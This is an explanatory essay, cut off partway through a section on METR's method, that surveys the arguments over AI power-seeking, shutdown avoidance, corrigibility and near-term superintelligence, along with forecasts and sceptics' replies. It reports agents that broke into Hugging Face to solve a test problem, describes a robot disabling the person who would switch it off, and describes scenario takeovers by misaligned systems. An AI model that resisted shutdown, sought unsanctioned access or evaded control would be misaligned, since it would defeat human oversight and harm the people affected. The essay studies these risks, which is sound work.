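1. The robot pursues its goal. It predicts the results of its possible actions and takes the one that should lead to the most wins.
2. Becoming more capable does not change the goal. A robot could plan and predict better than any person and still count nothing but wins. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
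3. Some steps help with almost any goal. A robot that is off wins nothing, so it has a reason to stay on. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to get more. If its owners reprogrammed it to care about draughts, it would win fewer chess games, so it has a reason to stop them. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.
4. A sufficiently capable robot works all this out and finds ways to act on it, for example by copying itself to other computers.
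5. If it is also more capable than the people trying to stop it, it succeeds, and they cannot regain control.

The robot doesn't need to hate people or be conscious. People matter to it only because they can switch it off and they own the computers it could use.

The orthogonality thesis is fairly easy to accept as a claim about what is possible, since very capable people pursue all sorts of ends. But we can't infer from it which goals developers will actually produce. Step 4 also has a gap, because a reason to resist can be outweighed. If the robot would probably fail and be scrapped, cooperating is the better way to win games. This makes the argument harder to test, because a weak system would behave well whether or not its goals were dangerous. Its good behaviour is therefore limited evidence about a stronger system.

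Researchers have tried to make the phrase "almost any goal" precise. If the robot can end up in ten situations, one of which is being off, and its goal ranks them at random, being off comes first for only one goal in ten. The other nine give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), showing that in a range of simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals keeps more options open.

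In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that even when goals are picked at random, rational choice favours keeping those goals and keeping options open. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument gives weak support at best to the prediction of catastrophe.

Developers don't pick goals at random, either. A robot whose goal is to win one game this afternoon and then shut down has little reason to stay on overnight. Bostrom argues that even a machine with such a limited goal might keep gathering resources to check that it had succeeded, because it could never be completely certain. This would follow if the machine valued every tiny gain in certainty and didn't care how much time or resources checking took. A developer could avoid it by specifying that 99% certainty is enough,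 provided that training reliably produced the specified goal.

### The objection that intelligence is not ambition

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans have both because evolution rewarded both. Machines did not evolve by fighting for food, mates and status, so on this view there is no reason to expect them to want power unless someone builds in that desire.

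They are right that intelligence does not automatically bring ambition, and this is a good answer to films in which robots come to hate humanity. It doesn't answer Omohundro's argument about a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Russell made the same point about a robot that can't fetch coffee "if it's dead". In a public exchange with LeCun in 2019, he described a simple mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for delivering coffee, and its best strategy is to disable a person who might switch it off before that person can do so.

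LeCun replied that no competent engineer would build a robot with that objective and no safeguards and that developers would add new terms to the objective when they saw bad behaviour. This is a different objection, since LeCun concedes that a badly specified goal can be dangerous and relies on people to specify it well, or at least to correct it in time.

### The objection that trained models have no stable goals

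Omohundro was writing about a machine that compares outcomes and picks the best. Developers don't write a goal into a frontier model, and training might leave it with a large collection of habits that different requests bring out. The same model can argue for a proposal in one conversation and against it in the next. If nothing persists from task to task, the model has no lasting goal to protect.

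Omohundro expected consistent goals to emerge because inconsistency wastes an agent's resources. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will keep spending them to swap one for another and end up where it began. But training removes only the inconsistencies that lower a model's reward, and a model can do very well on its training tasks while many other inconsistencies remain.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that people could get superhuman abilities from a collection of AI services, each of which does a limited task and then stops. No single system would need lasting goals or long-term plans.

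A weaker version of the argument still holds. A goal that lasts only until a task is finished can give a model a reason to get around a restriction. Agents now work on tasks for long periods, and developers reward them for finishing. Pringle (2026) reports in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* that OpenAI described the models that broke into Hugging Face as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to a test problem. The models sought access as a means to an end, much as Omohundro's robot would, but their end was narrow and set by people. A takeover would require longer-lasting goals, or many systems whose short-term goals happen to push them in the same direction, and the argument from instrumental goals does not establish either condition.

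### The objection that people can build in deference

Russell thinks the argument is correct for machines that are certain of their goals, so he proposes making them uncertain. He worked out the mathematics with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two other colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot has a plan but isn't sure its owner would like it. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide whether to press the off switch. If the owner knows what they want, the robot can infer from a press that the plan was bad. A robot that is trying to do what the owner wants should therefore leave the switch working.

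In an invented example, a good plan is worth 10 points to the robot's owner, a bad one is worth −10, and switching the robot off is worth 0. If the robot is 60% sure that its plan is good, going ahead is worth 6 − 4 = 2 points on average. Waiting for the owner's decision is worth 6, because an owner who never errs allows the good plans and stops the bad ones.

| Robot's confidence in its plan | Go ahead | Switch off | Wait (owner never errs) | Wait (owner errs 10% of the time) |
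|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

In the bottom right case, the robot does better by ignoring its fallible owner. In this example, waiting is better than going ahead only while the owner's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. That estimate shrinks as the robot learns more, which weakens its reason to defer.

This matters because a confident robot can be wrong. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a robot that starts with mistaken assumptions about what people value can become confident in the wrong thing and stop deferring. Another approach is to make a system indifferent to whether anyone presses its off switch. Nate Soares and colleagues examined proposals of this kind in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found that none met all their requirements. These included that the system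 should not manipulate the person at the switch and that any successor it built should also defer.

None of this proves that deference is impossible. Developers can reward models for accepting correction, and if a model did so reliably, they would not need a proof that it would. Only tests can show whether the training works, including in situations the developers never tried.

### Reasoning, evidence and money

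The warnings of 2014 and 2015 relied almost entirely on reasoning. The Independent article came closest to offering data, but it listed products as milestones, including a quiz-show computer, without measuring the rate of progress or giving a way to derive a date from them. Gates's optimism in 2023 also rested on an analogy with cars and computers, part of which he has since rejected. The events of 2026 gave him and Musk examples they could cite that nobody had in 2014, but according to Pringle, Gates's August essay cites no specific example of AI's advances.

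Critics have often questioned the speakers' financial motives. Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 and later fell out with it. In March 2023 he incorporated a competitor, xAI, and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Critics said he wanted time to catch up. His posts about the singularity can now be suspected of being advertising, since a company that sells AI gains if investors believe the technology is about to transform everything. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that some people also called the Hugging Face break-in a marketing stunt.

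Gates had an obvious reason to be reassuring in 2023. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, as Fortune pointed out, and his post praised OpenAI's work and opposed a pause. His later warnings are harder to explain by self-interest, because he now wants governments to tax the use of AI. Hawking had no AI company, but his article named four non-profit institutes as the few places doing serious research on the risks. Its author note did not mention that his co-author Tegmark had co-founded one of them, the Future of Life Institute.

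These interests matter most when the public has only the speaker's word, as with Musk's claim to know how fast DeepMind was moving in 2014 and his posts about the singularity. They matter less for the argument from instrumental goals, because anyone can check its steps and Omohundro published it six years before any of the three men made it famous.

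## The case that automated AI research will bring superintelligence within a few years

Hawking, Gates and Musk explained why a very capable machine might be dangerous but gave little reason to expect one soon. The people who now expect superintelligence within a few years do so solely because AI systems are taking over the work of building AI systems. Several of these people run companies where this is happening.

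### The chain of reasoning

The argument has six links:

1. Agents take over the coding. AI research consists largely of writing and fixing software, so a researcher who directs agents can build and test more than one who types.
2. Agents take over the experiments. A person sets a goal, such as making a training program run faster, and the agents try variations and keep whatever works.
3. Agents take over the choice of experiments. Once they can judge which questions deserve scarce computing time, nobody needs to direct them.
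4. Many copies work at once. A company that has trained one good AI researcher can run as many copies as its computers allow, all of them faster than a person.
5. Each generation arrives sooner, because a larger and more capable workforce built it.
6. Within months or a few years, the systems are far better than people at AI research, and then at nearly every other intellectual task.

This is Good's argument with a timescale added and a lower starting requirement. AI only has to become good at AI research, whereas Good's first machine had to surpass people at everything.

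Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered the objection that AI lacks original ideas in *Import AI 455* (2026), an issue of his newsletter. He argued that AI research seldom needs ideas as original as the transformer, the network design behind today's frontier models. Most of the time, researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Clark thought in May that AI could already do much of this, but could not yet come up with radical new ideas. AI has since settled well-known open problems in mathematics. This weakens his reservation but doesn't remove it, because a computer can check a proof, while finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing may take months of expensive experiments.

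### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* tells this story month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two others. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose models do more and more of its research. The speed-up in the table is how many times faster OpenBrain's algorithms improve than they would with human researchers alone. The last figure comes from a supplementary forecast by the same team.

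| Date in the scenario | Model | What it can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Helps with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Runs experiments as well as top engineers, but is worse at choosing them | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any person | 4 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any person | 50 |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 | Superintelligence | 2,000 |

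AI 2027 allows for bottlenecks. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, yet progress is only four times faster because coding is no longer the bottleneck. In September, it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed. They make a year's progress in a week, and would make more with more computing power for experiments. Most of the acceleration therefore comes after AI gets better than people at deciding what to try.

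The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing despite signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, and by 2030 its successors have killed nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down, switches to models that are easier to monitor, and keeps control.

These dates were earlier than several of the forecasters themselves expected. According to the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Lifland work, the team's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's median was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timelines, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

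The group now forecasts a slightly weaker milestone, the automated coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that time horizons were growing faster than the two had assumed. A more subjective reason was that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo. He had thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at an 80% success rate, and he lowered this to one year. He estimates that time horizons double every four months, so that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

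In a later update, the AI Futures Project added a simpler method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028 if the count starts in summer 2026. If the speed-up in 2026 was only 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

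The group also estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. But very fast takeoffs look less likely in the revised model, because a better algorithm doesn't make AI more capable until a company has trained a model with it. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the dates later.

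### Which links people have observed

Agents now do much of the coding. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, according to the company's essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Clark. Agents can also run experiments towards a goal that someone else has set, and companies already use teams of them in parallel.

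The choice of experiments is only partly automated. In a safety project that Anthropic published in April, agents designed every experiment. But people chose the problem and how to score the results, and the findings did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Favaro and Clark think people still have the advantage in deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

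It is harder to tell whether AI is already making each generation arrive sooner. Favaro and Clark report that the length of task AI can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. That is an acceleration, but companies were also buying more computing power, so we can't tell from the doubling time alone how much of the acceleration came from AI's own work.

The remaining claim, that superintelligence would follow soon after AI research is automated, is entirely a projection. Nobody has seen a frontier model build its successor without people, let alone a series of successors.

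### Clark's odds

Clark gives the clearest forecast of the three company leaders. He sees about a 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, and gives a 30% chance for 2027. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that one could tell such a system, "Make a better version of yourself", and it would do so.

If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, Clark thinks that will reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods, and that people will have to invent something new. This makes his view unusually easy to test. However, his forecast is about automation, not superintelligence. A model might take a year to build a successor that is only slightly better.

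On control, Clark worries that small errors could build up. He calculates that if a method for keeping models aligned is 99.9% accurate in each generation, it is only about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. The calculation assumes that every generation adds new errors and nobody corrects the old ones. It doesn't show how likely a small flaw is to grow in this way.

### Amodei's warnings

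Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a shorter but less precise timescale. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from autonomously building its next generation. That September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build the next generation.

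In the same essay, Amodei wrote that he feared that within 6–12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He meant that such agents might be able to do this by September 2027, not that they would.

In November Amodei distinguished AI that helps with research from "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which each model builds the next with no human intervention or understanding. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI can't yet do this but may be able to in the near future. So he can consistently claim that self-improvement has started and that people still control it.

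### Altman's two statements

OpenAI reported progress toward automating AI research even as Altman seemed to retreat from saying "in the singularity" in July to "on the eve" of it in December. In September the company reported that it had reached its goal of building an automated research "intern" (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). It also said that its agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

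Altman was most likely using the word differently. ABC News took his July remark to mean that AI could now improve itself. In December, he was talking about what might happen if someone pushed "the button on full RSI", which nobody had yet done.

His attitude to the risk changed more clearly. In July he called the prospect "hugely positive" and some other companies' visions of the future terrifying. In December, according to Sanders, he said his confidence that full self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high" and that there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far" it could go. The Hugging Face break-in can't fully explain the change, because OpenAI had disclosed it days before the July podcast.

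OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had meanwhile published his own warning, *An Alien Mind* (2026). Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary summarises him as expecting recursive self-improvement within a few years, based on internal results. Altman still gives no date, and told his hosts that he couldn't make a confident prediction even about 2029.

### Anthropic's three futures

Favaro and Clark describe three ways that things could go from here.

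1. Progress stalls. Research judgement may not improve with more data and computing power, or chips and electricity may run short. Today's models would still change the economy as more people used them.
2. AI does most of the work of developing AI, but people still set the direction and judge the results. Companies get much more done with the same number of staff.
3. AI systems design and build their own successors. Computing power and the discovery of more efficient algorithms then determine the pace, and people mostly check what the systems do.

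Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has yet shown signs of levelling off. It considers the second future the likely one on present evidence, and the third plausible. It worries more about these two than about a stall because they would leave people less time to prepare. It is least certain how well people could keep models aligned in the third future, where rare faults in today's models could become more common with each generation until people lose control.

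Amdahl's law would limit progress in the second future, because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. If setting the direction is 5% of the work and AI does everything else instantly, the same people can get through at most 20 times as much. Anthropic has already run into a small version of this problem, since people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

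A twentyfold increase could still bring superintelligence within a few years, but an explosion like the one in *AI 2027* requires AI to take over the last 5% as well. Clark's 60% is the chance he gives AI of being able to do that by the end of 2028. His forecast is bolder than the essay he co-wrote, although the two are compatible if the second future leads quickly to the third.

### Acting on the belief

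On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on safeguards before each increase in capability. The following week, Altman called for common limits on how fast AI improves itself. Both proposals fit his stated belief, but neither requires much of OpenAI unless its competitors agree.

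In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had chosen on its own to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable.

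Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues during it. The 14-day wait would do more if the company kept to it throughout a takeoff, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

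People who think superintelligence may be near disagree about what to do. Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics often accuse Amodei of stoking fear to protect his market position or slow his competitors. The newsletter writer saanyaojha rejects this criticism in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* and sees Amodei as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to say what is coming. Critics can point to the timing, since Amodei announced the training delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. He has also argued that developers need not lose their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown,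 which would keep the leaders ahead if every company slowed down equally.

The best answer to the charge is that Anthropic has made sacrifices its competitors have not, though outsiders can't easily tell how large they are. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post by StanislavKrym, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and moved its computers to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it. A real delay would show that Amodei is sincere, but he could still be wrong about the dates.

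The AI Futures Project has no frontier model to sell, so the charge of commercial bias has less force against its forecasts. Kokotajlo writes that the group gives only limited weight to company researchers who say automation is close. But the group has few sources of data outside the companies. Kokotajlo's estimate of how quickly AI is speeding up coding relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees guessed how much the company's models had helped them.

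## The case that no singularity is near

The leading sceptics of 2026 mostly accept that AI is speeding up AI research, but they dispute what follows from that, for different reasons. Some think the gains won't compound. Others think institutions will determine how fast things change, whatever the models can do. Still others think today's kind of model can't become generally intelligent. Evidence that refuted one of these positions might not refute the others.

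### Claims that events have overtaken

Earlier sceptics often argued that AI could never do certain things, and much of what they said was wrong. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) gives examples of claims that a responsible sceptic should now avoid. One is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns in text without grasping any meaning. Another is that deep learning, the method behind today's models, would soon stop making progress.

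In 2026 OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Even if the models are only parroting, that is enough to settle some of the hardest questions in mathematics, and calling them parrots no longer helps anyone predict what they will fail at.

A more technical claim has held up just as badly. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that models which write one word fragment at a time are bound to go wrong in long answers. If each fragment has a chance *e* of being a mistake, an answer of *n* fragments is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 0.1% error rate and 10,000 fragments, that is about one chance in 22,000. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but models now routinely correct their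 own errors, and in mathematics and programming a computer can reject the errors they miss.

The arguments below don't depend on any of these claims. Most of the arguments would still hold if AI became better than people at mathematics and coding.

### Naam: fast progress without a runaway

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist known for his early forecasts of cheap solar power, denies only the runaway. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology has, and he thinks superintelligence has already arrived in some narrow fields. His case against an explosion goes like this:

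1. Real AI research is harder to automate than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding scores had led people to expect.
2. Extra AI activity produces much less extra research. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher.
3. Keeping up the pace takes ever more resources, and Anthropic reports that it has needed more powerful AI just to maintain its rate of progress.
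4. Automating all the research would not remove these diminishing returns. So AI could build its own successors without setting off an explosion.

He puts the feedback at roughly a fifth to a tenth of the strength it would need to sustain itself.

The figures in the second step imply that each doubling of token use came with only about 7% more experiments. At that rate, doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens. But companies run experiments on a limited supply of chips, so better agents might improve the experiments without adding many more. The figures are therefore good evidence of a bottleneck outside coding, but weaker evidence about how much the agents contributed.

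Naam would be wrong if AI progress kept speeding up while staff and computing power grew no faster than before. In September he saw no sign of acceleration, but in November METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

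In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) presents this as important evidence against Naam, but notes that METR relied on unpublished data and Anthropic's own capability index. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic also commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

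If METR is right, Naam was wrong about the recent trend, but he could still be right to doubt a runaway. A runaway requires the rate to keep rising, and we can't tell from a single doubling of the rate whether it will.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes the first step. In a passage Smith quotes, he argues that AI research is a lot like mathematics. In both, it helps to be persistent and to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and a model can practise thousands of times on problems with answers it can check. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects a similar jump in AI research, and superintelligence by 2030.

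The comparison works best for small experiments, because no company can afford thousands of full-scale training runs. Patel himself accepts part of the sceptics' case. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

### Lambert: losses at every step

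Nathan Lambert's argument draws on his experience of training language models. He wrote in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* in March 2026 that a runaway requires models to keep improving themselves, each generation to bring bigger gains than the last, and the process not to lose efficiency. Lambert thinks friction undermines all three conditions, so progress will look in hindsight more like a straight line than an exponential.

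The first source of friction is that agents are good at improving one number at a time, such as a model's prediction error. But a model with a lower error is not always more useful, and a leading model has to be good at many things. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He also recalls that automated model design caused excitement while he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but never changed how he worked.

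Friction also grows as a company adds agents. Lambert describes a researcher who gains a lot from running three or four at once. Some people can find useful work for 30 or 40, but hardly anyone can think of 300 or 400 good tasks a day. Models could assign the tasks themselves, but he expects that they would soon run short of good ones too.

Copies of one model also tend to have similar ideas. If each of a hundred agents has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If they all try the same approach, the chance stays at 1%. Real agents fall somewhere in between, and the more similar their attempts are, the less a company gains by adding more agents.

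Lambert's third source of friction is that people decide who gets computing power. He thinks companies are unlikely to give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of it to run experiments from start to finish. He thinks this slows progress only slightly but is a good reason to worry less about a sudden loss of control.

Later events have tested the second point. Lambert thought it would be "nearly impossible" to direct 10,000 agents at one problem, yet many people attribute OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution to a swarm of about that size. In October, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) found that extra agents help a company solve many problems faster, but that in the experiments so far, their benefit on harder problems falls off quickly and may stop altogether. Naam also warned that there was less experimental data than he would like.

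The Navier–Stokes result shows that a swarm of agents can contribute to a major discovery, but not how many of the agents were necessary or whether the method would work where answers are hard to check. A better test of Lambert's view would be whether agents, with little human direction, can discover a new approach to AI as important as the reasoning models of 2024, which improved their answers by working through a problem at length. He doubts they will. But he accepts that AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers, so his position is compatible with enormous changes by 2031.

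### Narayanan and Kapoor: institutions set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look mainly at what happens outside the laboratory. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite their huge effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, as some readers had thought.

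They separate three processes. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies need longer to turn these into dependable products. People and organisations then take longer still to change how they work, particularly where mistakes can kill. The slowest process limits how quickly AI can affect society, so they expect the effect to take decades. Electric motors are the standard example. Factory owners gained little when they simply replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their factories around many small motors.

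However, an AI company can use a new model for research as soon as the model is ready, even if hospitals take 20 years to adopt it. Slow adoption could therefore delay the effects on everyone else without delaying superintelligence.

In September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI had automated, Narayanan argued that people were confusing several different things about research inside AI companies. He said a company can delegate tasks to AI without fully automating them, and can automate every task without automating the whole process. Even automating the process might not speed up progress, and faster progress need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

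Narayanan's main evidence comes from software. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers. These companies release software moderately faster, and it's unclear how much better off their users are. He expects AI research to go the same way, with AI taking over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people doing the work in between, which is essential but hard to specify.

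Narayanan also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone consults similar models and ends up with similar ideas. He thinks it's probably too early to know whether this will hurt the AI companies.

His account of AI research would be wrong if a company removed people from the whole research process and its progress then sped up sharply. The wider thesis can be tested against a prediction he and Kapoor made in 2025, that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting world events.

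Narayanan calls the human bottleneck "a good thing" and essential for control, but he doesn't claim it will survive on its own. He thinks "full RSI" could upset the balance and suggests that governments regulate that kind of closed loop. He also welcomed OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. His position is less reassuring than its name suggests, because it depends partly on companies choosing to keep people involved. But he also doubts an explosion because the other bottlenecks lie outside the AI systems and would remain after full automation.

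### LeCun and Chollet: the wrong kind of model

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks today's language models are useful but will never reach real intelligence. He left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI is building "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of their own actions.

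LeCun gave his reasons in Seoul in October, in remarks covered by the Chinese news report IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). They come to this:

1. Language models learn by predicting what comes next in a sequence.
2. This works well for code and mathematics, where the sequences are fairly predictable.
3. Most information about the physical world is much harder to predict.
4. General intelligence requires an understanding of that world.
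5. So the next breakthrough will come from a different kind of system.

LeCun's evidence is that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. In earlier talks, he also estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly two million bytes a second through the eyes, or about 10¹⁴ bytes in total. A large language model trains on about the same amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

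The calculation shows how much data children get from looking around, but not that they need it. Children who are blind from birth get none of this data and still develop general intelligence. They do learn by touching things and moving around, so LeCun could still be right that a model needs some experience of acting in the world.

The second step is a more serious problem for anyone who uses LeCun's argument against an imminent singularity. Much of AI research is code and mathematics. If language models can become excellent AI researchers without being able to drive, they might discover the missing method themselves. His argument would then be no reason to expect a long wait, even if it is right about language models. It would be wrong about language models too if one could control a robot that learned unfamiliar household jobs as quickly as a teenager.

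LeCun also denies that people are about to lose control of AI. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he considers incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in "totally preventable". He says that the agents did what their developers had asked, and that the test environments meant to contain them were badly designed. But OpenAI had asked its models to solve a test problem, not to attack another company. Better containment might well have stopped them. However, LeCun also says that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which is a reason to doubt that they will build better containment.

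François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, has a different objection to calling today's models intelligent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how many it has. A model that has practised millions of programming problems may be very skilled without being very intelligent in this sense. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule connecting them and apply it to a new grid.

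Early language models did very badly at this, but in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved about 76% of a set of unpublished puzzles. Chollet accepted that this was a real advance in adapting to new problems, and he has since produced harder tests. He says general AI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. In 2025 he said he had cut his estimate of the time until general AI from about ten years to about five, so he is no longer a good authority for the view that it is far off.

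Chollet made an earlier, separate argument against an explosion in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries give scientists better tools for making more discoveries. The number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially, yet he judged that progress had been roughly linear because each field gets harder as it advances. He also argued that a mind's surroundings limit what it can achieve, so a more intelligent brain on its own would not achieve much.

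Yudkowsky replied that year that chimpanzees and early humans lived in similar surroundings, but only humans went on to build a civilisation. This answers the point about surroundings well. The point about science is harder to dismiss, but all of its evidence comes from a period when the researchers were human. Developments in mathematics in 2026 suggest that a field can speed up abruptly when AI systems start contributing to the research. If the same happened across the experimental sciences, most of Chollet's argument would fail.

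### Williams: the direction and the speed

Williams divides the believers' view into three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, superintelligence will quickly follow, and it will transform the world soon after. He thinks the believers are right about the direction of all three, but that their case for the speed and scale is weaker. Self-improvement could be slower than they expect, superintelligence more uneven, and the transformation more gradual.

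One of Naam's reasons is that the believers predict the largest and fastest change in human history, and such predictions are nearly always wrong, so people should start out doubtful. Evidence can reduce that doubt. Someone who gives the believers a 2% chance, then sees results that are 20 times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong, should raise that chance to about 29%. But the proofs of 2026 may be far less than 20 times as likely on the believers' view, because Naam also expects very fast progress. Evidence that AI is improving quickly therefore does little to separate the two positions. Only evidence about whether AI progress speeds up further progress can do that.

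Williams admits that he knows of no decisive argument for scepticism, so sceptics must accept that the believers might be right. Even if the sceptics are right about the explosion, AI might still surpass people soon. In his introduction to Naam's September post, Smith wrote that AI will probably soon be far better than people in most or all respects, with or without a singularity.

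## How fast AI ability is growing, and what the measures leave out

Naam and the forecasters he criticises agree that AI is improving quickly but disagree about whether the improvement is speeding up. The best-known evidence is a chart from METR that plots the length of task each new model can finish. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often post the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Whether the chart supports that claim depends on how METR makes it.

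### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's researchers introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It has five steps:

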